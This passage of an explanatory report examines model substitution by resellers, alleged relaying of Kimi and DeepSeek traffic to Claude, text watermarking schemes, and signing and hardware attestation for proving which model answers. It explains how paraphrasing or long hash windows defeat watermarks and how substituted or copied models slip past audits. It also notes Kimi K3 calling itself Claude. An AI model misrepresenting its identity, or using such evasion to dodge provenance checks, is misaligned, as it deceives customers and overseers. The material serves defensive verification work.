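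These figures matter most to safety researchers. A team that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through one of these services would have reported it as harder to misuse than it was. A team that found an attack working on a shadow API might not be able to reproduce it on the official service. To illustrate the wider cost, the researchers assumed that 30 per cent of the 187 papers had to repeat their experiments. This would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, nearly all of it for researchers' time.

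### What a mismatch shows about the seller

Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model by name but its fingerprint matches another. The mismatch does not establish what the seller knew or intended. The researchers add that fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a match is evidence that a particular model is answering but does not prove it.

This caution matters because a reseller may not control what it sells. Some probably buy their access from other resellers, any of which could substitute a cheaper model without telling the next. The operator of a small service could then be deceived along with its customers. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts it traced to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which shows that several parties can share one hidden route to a model.

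The pricing still gives some reason for suspicion. Service A charged the full official price for a "GPT-5" that didn't match GPT-5, and more than seven times the official price for its Gemini 2.0 Flash. Service H charged 9 per cent above the official price for a "GPT-4o mini" that matched Qwen2.5-7B. If the matches are right, someone in the supply chain kept the difference between the price of a well-known model and the cost of running another one.

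The audit covers 24 endpoints at three services over four months. The researchers do not extend its results to the other 14 services, and they note that a service that passed one week could switch models the next. Several resellers outside the study have since added "model verification passed" badges to their price lists, but customers can't check these badges any more easily than they can check the model's name.

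### Claude's answers under other companies' names

Some services have been accused of presenting a well-known assistant's answers as those of their own model. An early case involved Reflection 70B, a model built on Meta's Llama. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced it as the best open model in the world. Outside testers who ran the published parameters could not reproduce the announced scores. The developers also offered a version online, and users who questioned it reported signs that Claude was answering, including replies that left out the word "Claude". Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied that he had run any other company's model behind the service. Because the parameters were public, outsiders could at least see that the online version behaved differently from the published one.

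In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had answered some Kimi customers with Claude. Its evidence was requests that arrived at Anthropic's own servers. Each fraudulent account sent an average of about 56 requests over ten days, or fewer than six a day, and most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Traffic spread this thinly could pass for that of ordinary customers.

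According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the relayed questions came from live conversations with customers, unlike the usual bulk queries of a distillation campaign. Relaying would help Moonshot by giving its customers strong answers and the company training examples based on real problems.

Anthropic makes a similar allegation against DeepSeek. Programmers often use an assistant through a coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the independent OpenCode, and many of these tools can run on another company's model. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of such tools, tagged the users it found, and relayed requests from selected users to Claude Opus. If so, an auditor who sent test questions directly to DeepSeek, rather than through a coding tool, would probably have received answers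 from DeepSeek's own model and found nothing wrong.

The people affected thought they were dealing with a Chinese company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic judges was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked the assistant to look for abnormal behaviour in surveillance-camera records of a single person. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the full specifications of an important AI project. An IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed working credentials for a government database. According to Anthropic, all three had in effect handed this material to an American company. 林 points out that one firm can brand a service, another can supply the model and a third can receive the data.

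Anthropic can see directly which requests reached Claude, but attributing them to Moonshot and DeepSeek requires further evidence, which it hasn't published. Anthropic also states that Moonshot displayed Claude's answers to Kimi users, but doesn't explain how it established this. Its report is inconsistent about consent. It describes the relaying as silent and says that one engineer had no way of knowing about it, but Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

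Anthropic does not give the share of Kimi's traffic that the requests made up, so it is impossible to tell how likely a Kimi user was to get an answer from Claude. It also does not give the dates of the ten-day period, which leaves unclear whether the alleged relaying was connected to the days in July when Kimi K3 called itself Claude.

Neither company has publicly answered the allegation, as far as the press reports show. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a query that arrived outside office hours. In July, a Moonshot employee posted a sarcastic response to the White House's distillation claim but did not address relaying. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, the White House's claim included an allegation about an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models.

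The Chinese government seems to have taken the allegation seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies after Anthropic claimed they routed sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation doesn't establish that the claim is true, and it concerns where the data went more than whether customers were misled about the model. It could still produce the best evidence, since a regulator can demand the companies' internal records and Anthropic cannot.

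### Genuine models from undisclosed sellers

Some hidden services do appear to supply the model they advertise. While investigating biological research on its platform, Anthropic found a reseller's Claude account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the real Claude in a few days. Anthropic did not know who these customers were. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

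In other cases the seller hides its own identity. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies it accuses of distilling Claude, set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to its owner. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges for training. A fingerprint test of such a service could confirm that the customer was talking to Claude, but it would not reveal who was keeping the conversation.

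Anthropic describes a different practice at Xiaomi, which ran its users' past conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to those users. They got answers from the model they had chosen but lost their privacy, so the case is one of data protection rather than impersonation.

### Whether anyone has deceived users with a trained copy

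Fake assistants aimed at the general public have so far needed little technical imitation. The fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads of 2026 copied only the brand, and the fraudulent "Plus 5.6" bot ran on ChatGPT itself, so its makers did not need to copy the model's behaviour.

Neither the audit nor Anthropic's allegations describe a seller who trained a model on a famous assistant's answers and sold it as the original. The substitutes in the audit that looked cheap most closely matched widely available open models, and the relays used the real Claude. A trained copy would fall between the two, and a seller might not bother with one. An open model needs no extra training and can come close to the advertised model on easy questions, and relaying through accounts opened with stolen cards can deliver the genuine model for very little money.

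The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there are none, because the available tests could hardly confirm one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently faithful copy could pass both of their tests, and that testing from outside can't establish whether a substitute is a distilled model, a compressed one or simply a different version. A good copy at one of the 24 endpoints would most likely appear among the 13 that LLMmap matched correctly, while a poor one would appear as a mismatch, indistinguishable from an ordinary swap.

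If two of the 24 endpoints had run good copies, and the tests caught such a copy one time in five, the probability that both passed would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The one-in-five figure is invented, since nobody has measured how often these tests catch a purpose-built copy. At that rate, an audit of this size could easily miss a practice that affected one endpoint in twelve.

Customer complaints are unlikely to fill the gap, since even customers who notice the answers getting worse may blame an update. Sellers also disappear, as four of the 17 services did, probably along with their records.

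The relays were discovered because every relayed request passed through Anthropic's servers, where the company could count it. A copy sends nothing to the original model's maker after training. The maker may have records of the accounts that collected the answers, but it can't tell from them where the resulting model is running or under what name. Confirming a case would probably take evidence from inside the seller's business, such as model files, invoices or testimony from someone who worked there.

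## Watermarks in an assistant's output

A company can't follow a copy of its assistant after someone has trained it, but it can watermark the assistant's answers before anyone collects them. A watermark is a statistical signal in the wording that readers don't notice but the holder of a secret key can detect. Companies use watermarks mainly to separate machine writing from human writing. In cases of impersonation, a watermark might also show that a text came from the assistant whose name appears on it, or that a developer trained another model on the assistant's answers.

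### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that shifts the model's probabilities before it chooses each token. Much later research builds on this scheme.

1. The software combines the previous token with the secret key and computes a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
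2. The hash sets the starting point of a random number generator, which divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens, for example a quarter.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token in the usual way.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "sofa" or "couch", "sofa" is green, and δ is 2. Adding 2 to its score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so the probability of "sofa" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. Suppose instead that the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99 per cent. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 93 per cent. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words would fit. A simpler version of the scheme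 bans red tokens, which would stop the model from writing "Obama" when it was red.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists later from the text alone, without the model. The detector counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number, the usual size of its random variation. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Only about two in a million unmarked texts of this length would contain 80 or more green tokens.

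Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as marked when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A 200-token text reaches this threshold at 75 green tokens. The rate could be higher for a text that keeps repeating one phrase, because a pair such as "Barack Obama" would count as green every time or never. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

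A high score on the test rejects only the hypothesis that whoever produced the text had no knowledge of the lists. It shows that the lists influenced the wording somehow, but not that the key holder's model wrote the text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person could produce marked text by following the procedure by hand. A model trained on marked text is a more likely source than a person doing this.

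### How much text a detector needs

If the model was certain to write a particular word, no scheme of this kind can mark that word without changing the answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples of such low-entropy text, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard line of computer code. In each, the first few tokens largely determine the rest, so a person and a model would write the same thing.

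The researchers proved a lower limit on the average number of green tokens in marked text:

average G ≥ γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) × S × T, where α = e^δ.

S measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and falls as the model becomes more certain. In one experiment with a small open model, γ was 0.5, δ was 2 and S averaged 0.807, so the formula gave a minimum expected count of 142 green tokens in 200, compared with 100 by chance. The measured average was 159.5. The detector found the mark in 98.4 per cent of the texts. Those it missed were all in the quarter with the lowest entropy, and were typically passages the model had memorised.

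A weaker mark takes a longer text to detect. Let e be the share of green tokens above γ. In the example with 80 green tokens in 200 and γ = 0.25, e is 0.15. By the z formula, reaching a z of 4 with this γ takes 3/e² tokens.

| Share of green tokens | Extra share (e) | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.15 | about 130 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 1,200 |
| 26.5% | 0.015 | about 13,300 |

This is the same square law as in the coin-toss test. It matters especially for AI agents, because much of what they exchange is code, tables and forms, where the next token is often predictable. A supplier's price list, for example, may contain too little freely chosen wording for a purchasing agent to detect any watermark.

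### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind designed its text watermark, SynthID-Text, for a commercial service. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the watermark picks each token through a small knockout tournament.

The software computes a random-looking seed from the last four tokens and the secret key. From the seed it derives several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and arranges them in pairs. In each pair, the token with the higher score under the first function advances, and the software breaks ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares them under the second function, and compares the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next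 token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds and replaced the tournament with a faster calculation where that saved time.

To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher.

When exactly two candidates compete in each match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Suppose the model answers "heads" to a coin-toss question 70 per cent of the time, and the tournament has one round. If "heads" scores 1 and "tails" scores 0, "heads" wins unless both draws are tails, so its probability is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. If the scores are reversed, "heads" wins only when both draws are heads, so its probability is 0.7², or 49 per cent. If the scores are equal, its probability stays at 70 per cent. Equal scores occur half the time and each of the other cases a quarter of the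 time, so the average is exactly 70 per cent.

That average is taken over many seeds. A person who asks the same question again supplies the same preceding words, so the seed may be the same and the answers may come out at 91 per cent heads every time. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety between responses for this reason. Repeated seeds also complicate the identification tests, because an auditor with an unmarked reference model could mistake the maker's own watermark for a sign of a substituted model. Gao and colleagues' batch comparison often flagged watermarked versions of the right model.

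Google DeepMind tested how watermarking affects users by sending a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01 per cent higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. A smaller study, in which raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side, also found no significant difference. In a test on an open model, watermarking added 0.57 per cent to the time per token. The live trial measured only whether users who chose to rate answers liked them. The researchers measured detection separately, on open models.

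### Which assistants mark their text, and what the law requires

After the trial, Google switched the watermark on in Gemini. Other companies had little reason to follow until Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems in the EU to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form so that people can detect that it is artificial. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems launched on or after that date and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's member states adopted on 29 June. Companies do not have to mark text already in circulation before August, according to the law firm Cobalt. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives the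 maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act sets the goal but doesn't specify a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one in detail for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories promise to put an invisible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, though they acknowledge that it may be less reliable there than in very long text. A PDF or Word file also needs digitally signed metadata (information stored alongside the content), but plain text has nowhere to store it. Signatories must offer a free detector, though for plain text they may limit it to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because an unreliable result could mislead the public. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that someone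 checking a text of unknown origin doesn't have to try each company's detector.

The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) cautions that signing does not guarantee compliance, and that nobody yet knows who would be liable if a third party stripped the mark and spread the content. Liu and colleagues also list labelling rules in China and California.

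Article 50 gives only limited help against impersonation, because it covers whether an AI produced a text, not which AI did. A seller could sell an imitation model as Claude, add its own watermark to every answer and meet this duty, although it might break consumer law. The code encourages companies to record the names of the system and its maker, but this is optional and applies only to metadata.

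InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that the major vendors introduced statistical text watermarks around 2 August. The evidence for individual companies is uneven. Anthropic signed the code, and the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) says Claude's text and files have been marked since 2 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the policy also applies outside Europe. In its own announcement, Anthropic commits to marking the output of its new models, which leaves some doubt about whether the older Claude models started at the same time.

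OpenAI's position is less clear. The Next Web reported that OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to put Google's SynthID mark in its images. The newsletter God of Prompt, a weak source but the most specific one, reported around August that OpenAI had signed the code but had not publicly introduced a text watermark in ChatGPT. The transition period for older systems has since ended, so ChatGPT should now mark its text if OpenAI met the deadline, but nobody can check this by reading the answers.

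### Detecting that a model trained on marked text

Training on watermarked answers leaves only a faint preference for green tokens, so a company that suspects a rival of distilling its assistant learns little from running the ordinary detector on a few of the rival's replies. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found ways to add up that preference over a large amount of text. They call watermarked text radioactive because it leaves traces in a model trained on it.

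The researchers had a watermarked version of Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They then trained Llama-1, an older model, on mixtures in which 0 to 100 per cent of the text was watermarked. The watermark had no clear effect on the trained models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

They then scored up to hundreds of thousands of tokens from each student. In 600,000 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 150,000 green tokens would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 335. A green share of 25.24 per cent, about 1,430 tokens more than expected, would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. In a single reply of 200 tokens, the same preference would add only about half a green token.

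The strength of the evidence depended on what the company knew. The table gives p-values, where p is the probability that a model not trained on watermarked text would score at least as high.

| What the company has | It can run the student and see its probabilities | It sees only the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the answers the student trained on | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
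| No such record | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

Most commercial disputes fall in the bottom right cell, since a rival would collect answers through accounts that the company can't identify and would keep its model's parameters private. Sander and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries in that case. A published model is easier to test because the company can feed it watermarked text and check whether each next token it predicts is green. The watermarked text puts the model in the situations where a trace is most likely to appear.

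The test can produce confident false accusations unless it excludes repeated sequences. The company prompts the student with marked text, so a student that repeats words from the prompt also repeats their green tokens. When the researchers counted these repeats, models that had never been trained on marked text had average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded them, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

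Further training on human-written text weakened the evidence but didn't eliminate it. For a student with 10 per cent marked data, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The evidence was also much weaker when the company tested the student in a different language from the marked text. A company that doesn't know which language or subject its rival collected can test for each separately and combine the results.

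A low p-value is stronger evidence than an inherited name, but text from the web can confound both. Marked text from Gemini and Claude is now spreading across the web, so a developer who trains on ordinary web pages will pick up some of it. The test can show that a model learned from marked text, but not whether the developer bought the answers, scraped them from an assistant or came across them by accident. A strong trace from a specialised subject would make accident less likely.

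The method also came too late for the best-known accusations. Anthropic's announced marking began in August 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3 and after the exchanges it attributed to Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in its February report. Unless Anthropic had marked Claude's answers earlier without announcing it, it has no watermark to look for in those models.

It is unclear whether the method would work on today's commercial watermarks. Sander and colleagues scored 30,000 tokens from students trained entirely on watermarked text. They varied the watermark's window, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 0.04 with four, which is too weak to support an accusation. A longer window allows many more token combinations, so each one appears less often in the student's training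 data. Dathathri and colleagues used a window of four in their experiments with SynthID-Text. Sander and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, which is a different scheme, but a company that relied on it to detect distillation might need far more text.

### Copies that write marked text

If a student learns the preference strongly enough, the ordinary detector will identify its text as watermarked. To investigate when this happens, Gu and colleagues had a watermarked Llama 2 model write 640,000 passages of 256 tokens each and trained an unwatermarked version of the same model on them. They then had the student write 200-token texts without watermarking software and checked them with the teacher's key.

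Besides the green list, the tests covered a scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that gives each token a random score and favours tokens that combine a high score with a high probability. The table shows the p-value of a typical text, where a low value means a clear mark.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens in the window | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
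| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Aaronson | 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Aaronson | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

With a window of 0, the green list never changes, and the student reproduced the watermark almost perfectly. With a window of one token, the p-values correspond under the z formula to roughly 100 green tokens in 200 for the teacher and 80 for the student, compared with 50 in unmarked text. The text in the earlier example, with 80 green tokens and a z of 4.9, could therefore have come from a copy. A detector with a threshold of 4 would accept text from either model.

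The company might notice that the copy's mark is weaker. But genuine answers also score lower when the subject leaves little choice of wording, so a single middling score can't show whether an answer came from the copy. Over dozens of long replies on similar subjects, the difference between 100 and 80 green tokens would be obvious to anyone who could see the scores, but not to someone who gets only a yes or a no from the detector.

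Using a watermark to trace copies of an assistant conflicts with using it to show that an answer is genuine. If students learn the mark easily, the company can trace them, but their answers may also look genuine. A mark that students can't learn prevents this, but the company then loses its evidence of distillation. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) raises a similar trade-off between a watermark's robustness and the ability to detect training on it when many participants train one shared model.

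The conflict is only partial, because the company can collect thousands of answers from a suspect model while a customer usually judges one. With a window of two tokens, Sander and colleagues could detect training with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ from 30,000 tokens of the student's text. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with the same window, the student's typical text scored 0.1, far from passing. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different watermark strengths and training material, but it suggests that some settings make a copy traceable without making its individual answers look genuine.

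That range may shrink as the student gets more data. Gu and colleagues used a related method that trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities. When they trained five times longer, the typical p-value for a two-token window fell from 0.1 to 0.012, with no sign that the improvement was levelling off. A company choosing a watermark would have to guess how much of its output a determined rival could collect. Both teams worked with small Llama models and research watermarks, so their results are weak evidence of how well a student would learn the marks in Gemini or Claude.

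### Marks that are harder to forge

Several research groups have shown that text can contain a company's watermark even if the company's model didn't write it, so Gu and colleagues advise against using watermarks to blame a particular model.

The weakness comes partly from the type of key. In the green-list scheme, anyone who can check the mark can also write it, because both tasks need the same lists. If a company published its key so that anyone could verify a text, anyone could also forge the mark. If the company keeps the key private, outsiders have to trust the company's own check, even in a dispute over a damaging answer, where it has a stake in the result.

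A watermark can carry a digital signature, which the company creates with a private key that it never shares and anyone can check with the matching public key. Gu and colleagues list several designs with separate public and private keys, including a publicly detectable watermark that Fairoze and colleagues proposed in 2023. In a typical design, the software lets the model write an opening passage, computes a signature for it, then steers the choice of later words to encode the signature's bits. A reader's software recovers the bits and uses the public key to check them against the opening passage.

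A copy trained on an assistant's signed outputs could learn the assistant's style but not how to sign new text, because each signature depends on the exact passage and computing a valid one requires the private key.

This protection needs a lot of text. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. If the software hid one bit in every four tokens, the signature alone would take 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so most everyday replies would be too short to hold one. The wording must also be flexible, which rules out most code and tables. In the simplest version, changing a single word of the signed passage makes the signature invalid. Designers can add spare bits to repair damage to the encoded signature, but these need even more text.

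A signed watermark also can't help the company trace a model trained on its outputs. Valid signatures look like random bits and differ from text to text, so the model has no consistent preference to learn. Someone can also paste a genuine signed passage below a question the user never asked, and the passage will still verify because the signature doesn't cover the context. Signing the whole response and keeping the signature separate from the text avoids the need for a passage long enough to hold it, but the signature is lost when someone copies only the words.

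Companies can also defend an ordinary watermark by controlling the detector. The code encourages signatories to limit the number of requests to it, and requires them to test whether someone could alter or copy a mark to misrepresent where content came from. It also entitles users to a signed record of each detection result, with a timestamp and a digital summary of the text. The record prevents a company from denying a result later, but the result may still be wrong.

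A company could instead store every answer and look up any disputed text. If the records are complete and a marked text is missing from them, it probably came from somewhere else, which a watermark alone cannot show. Dathathri and colleagues object that this requires keeping all of users' interactions, which creates privacy risks. The code allows logging as a supplement to marking but not as a substitute.

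### When the mark is missing

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a text did not come from a particular assistant. The text may be too short, since the code exempts very short text and requires watermarks only above 200 tokens. It may date from before August 2026 or come from an older model. It may also consist of facts, quotations or computer code that allow little choice of wording. This problem may be growing, because Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models. The 98.4 per cent detection rate for the green list came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the method may succeed less often with a leading assistant.

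Editing can also weaken a watermark, though the green-list mark can survive a good deal of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a marked text of 1,000 tokens would have a z of about 6.3 even after the 200 most damaging single-token changes, assuming the strict version of the scheme, in which every token starts out green. Rewriting a whole text replaces many more tokens, and Dathathri and colleagues list paraphrasing by another model among the known weaknesses of their watermark. An employee who asks a second assistant to shorten or translate a reply may remove the mark without meaning to.

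Anyone who downloads an open model's parameters can generate text without the watermarking step. Gu and colleagues tried building the watermark into the parameters so that it would appear whatever software a user ran, but further training on ordinary text removed it. A copy that learned the watermark from an assistant's outputs could lose it in the same way, so a model without the watermark may still have been trained on those outputs.

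Missing marks can still be evidence against a reseller if the customer knows that the maker marks the model in question and has several long, freely worded replies straight from the reseller. If the detector finds the mark in 90 per cent of such replies from the genuine model, and the replies are independent, it would miss the mark in five replies in a row from an honest service only once in 100,000 times. The reseller might instead have altered the text, which a customer would also want to know.

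The customer would need access to the detector, but the code allows companies to refuse the general public access for plain text. A positive result would also not rule out the most common swaps. If a company uses one key for all its models, text from its cheapest model would pass as text from its most expensive one.

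## Proof of which model is answering

Claude, a model trained on Claude's answers and a person can all write the same sentence, so the words alone don't prove which of them wrote it. Tests on the text can show that one origin is more likely than another, and a watermark can show that a secret key influenced the wording, but a good enough copy may pass both. To prove where an answer came from, the source has to supply something a copy can't learn from answers, such as a signature made with a secret key or evidence about the model's actual parameters.

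Anthropic acknowledged in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that users currently can't check whether a response came from the model a developer names or from one substituted by a routing service or an attacker.

The proof a customer needs depends on whom the customer suspects. If the customer doubts a reseller, confirmation from the maker of the genuine model may be enough. If the customer thinks the maker itself might be serving a cheaper model under the genuine model's name, the evidence has to come from a source other than the maker.

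### A connection to the maker's own service

The simplest proof is the one browsers already use for banking. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs a certificate linking a public key to a domain name. When a customer's software connects to the maker's official address, the server presents the certificate and signs fresh data with the matching private key. The software checks both signatures, and the two sides agree on a temporary key that protects everything they send afterwards.

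All commercial AI services use TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, and it costs almost nothing. It shows that the answer came from a computer controlled by the domain's owner and was not altered on the way. A company that can buy directly from the model's maker therefore has little reason to worry about resellers.

A website's certificate gives a reseller's customer less assurance, because the protected connection ends at the reseller's server. A certificate also authenticates only a domain name, so a fraudster who registers a similar name can obtain a valid one. The fake "Plus 5.6" bot was on the real ChatGPT site, where the certificate was genuine. The connection also doesn't show which model the domain's owner is running. In 2025, OpenAI's own service sometimes switched models during a conversation.

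The connection also leaves no evidence for later. Both sides hold the same temporary key, so either the customer or the server could have written the saved record. If someone has a screenshot of a dangerous answer, neither they nor the maker can use the connection to prove whether the maker's service produced it.

### A signature on each response

A maker could close that gap by signing every answer. Its server would compute a hash of the model's name and version, the customer's request, the answer and the time, then sign the hash with the maker's private key. The reseller would forward the signature with the answer. The customer's software would compute the same hash from its own copy of the request and the answer, and check the signature with the public key on the maker's website.

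Suppose a reseller claims to sell Claude but answers with a cheap open model. It can't produce Anthropic's signature. If it attaches a signature from an earlier genuine answer, the hash won't match the customer's request. If it forwards the question to Claude but first cuts the attached document in half, Anthropic will sign the shortened request and the customer's check will fail. Zhang and colleagues listed such cuts among the ways a shadow API can spoil a genuine model's answers.

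As with signed watermarks, a model trained on signed answers can't learn to sign new ones. In a common scheme, a separate signature takes 64 bytes, however short the answer is. It works equally well for code and price lists.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This is a good objection if the suspect is the model's maker, but a weak one if the suspect is a reseller. If Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, had signed every Kimi answer, the signatures would have been valid even on the answers that Anthropic alleges Claude wrote, because a signature proves that the signer stands behind an answer but not where the answer came from. Even so, a company that signs a false model name gives its customers a lasting record of the false claim, which they don't have now.

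Anthropic's developer interface already attaches a signature to Claude's written reasoning. When a program sends the reasoning back later in a conversation, Anthropic's servers use the signature to confirm that nobody has changed it. Customers can't check the signature themselves, so it falls short of the scheme described here.

### Hardware attestation

Trusting a maker's signature means trusting the maker to be honest about what its computers run. Hardware attestation moves part of that trust to the company that made the chip. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. The chip can then sign a report of which software it loaded there.

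Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, recommended this route after testing the alternatives. They looked mainly at a hard case, in which a provider runs the right model in a compressed form. Four kinds of text classifier distinguished original models from compressed versions with 48.7 to 51.7 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Compression also barely changed scores on standard tests. It lowered the score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the MMLU exam questions from 78.17 to 77.84 per cent.

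On larger models, statistically comparing batches of answers detected the compressed version when it supplied every answer. When it supplied only a fifth of them, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest service. The researchers also tried removing chance by having each model always pick its likeliest next word. Over 100 questions, the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, so a mismatch was not evidence of a swapped model. The word probabilities that some services report gave a stronger signal, but Anthropic did not provide them in March 2025.

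Cai and colleagues then outlined a protected service for open models. Suppose a law firm rents Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a hosting company and wants to check that it's getting that model. The exchange could go as follows.

1. The chip maker has already put a secret key in the host's processor and issued a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its start-up command. A program among the start-up files checks the rest of the disk, so the measurement indirectly covers the software that runs the model.
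3. That software loads the model's parameters, computes their hash and stops if it isn't the hash of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A graphics chip with its own protection does most of the arithmetic and exchanges data with the processor over an encrypted channel.
4. The software creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
5. The law firm's software sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
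6. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a hash of the new public key and the challenge.
7. The firm's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the challenge is its own, that the measurement matches the published source code, and that the public key belongs to whoever is at the other end of its connection.
8. If all four checks succeed, it sends the firm's question over that connection and accepts the answer that comes back.

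Each check stops a different kind of substitution. If the host loads another model, the software in step 3 won't start. If the host edits the software so that it starts anyway, the measurement changes. An old report contains the wrong challenge, and a computer placed between the firm and the protected machine has the wrong public key.

Comparing hashes works however closely a copy resembles the original. In the coin example, it took about 13,000 replies to tell apart two models that answer "heads" 69 and 70 per cent of the time. Their parameters would have entirely different hashes, so one comparison would be enough.

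The protection slowed the service a little. Cai and colleagues measured it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% fewer |
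| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% fewer |

The researchers considered the last row the most important because a commercial host serves many customers at once and charges by the token. These figures don't show how much overhead protection would add for the leading assistants, which are far larger and run across many chips.

The host of a secret model can keep the parameters private and publish only their hash, and Cai and colleagues would accept a model name as sound if it always has the same hash. That rules out a quiet change of model but not impersonation, because an imitation sold as "Claude" from the first day would also have the same hash every time. The customer needs Anthropic to confirm which hash is Claude's.

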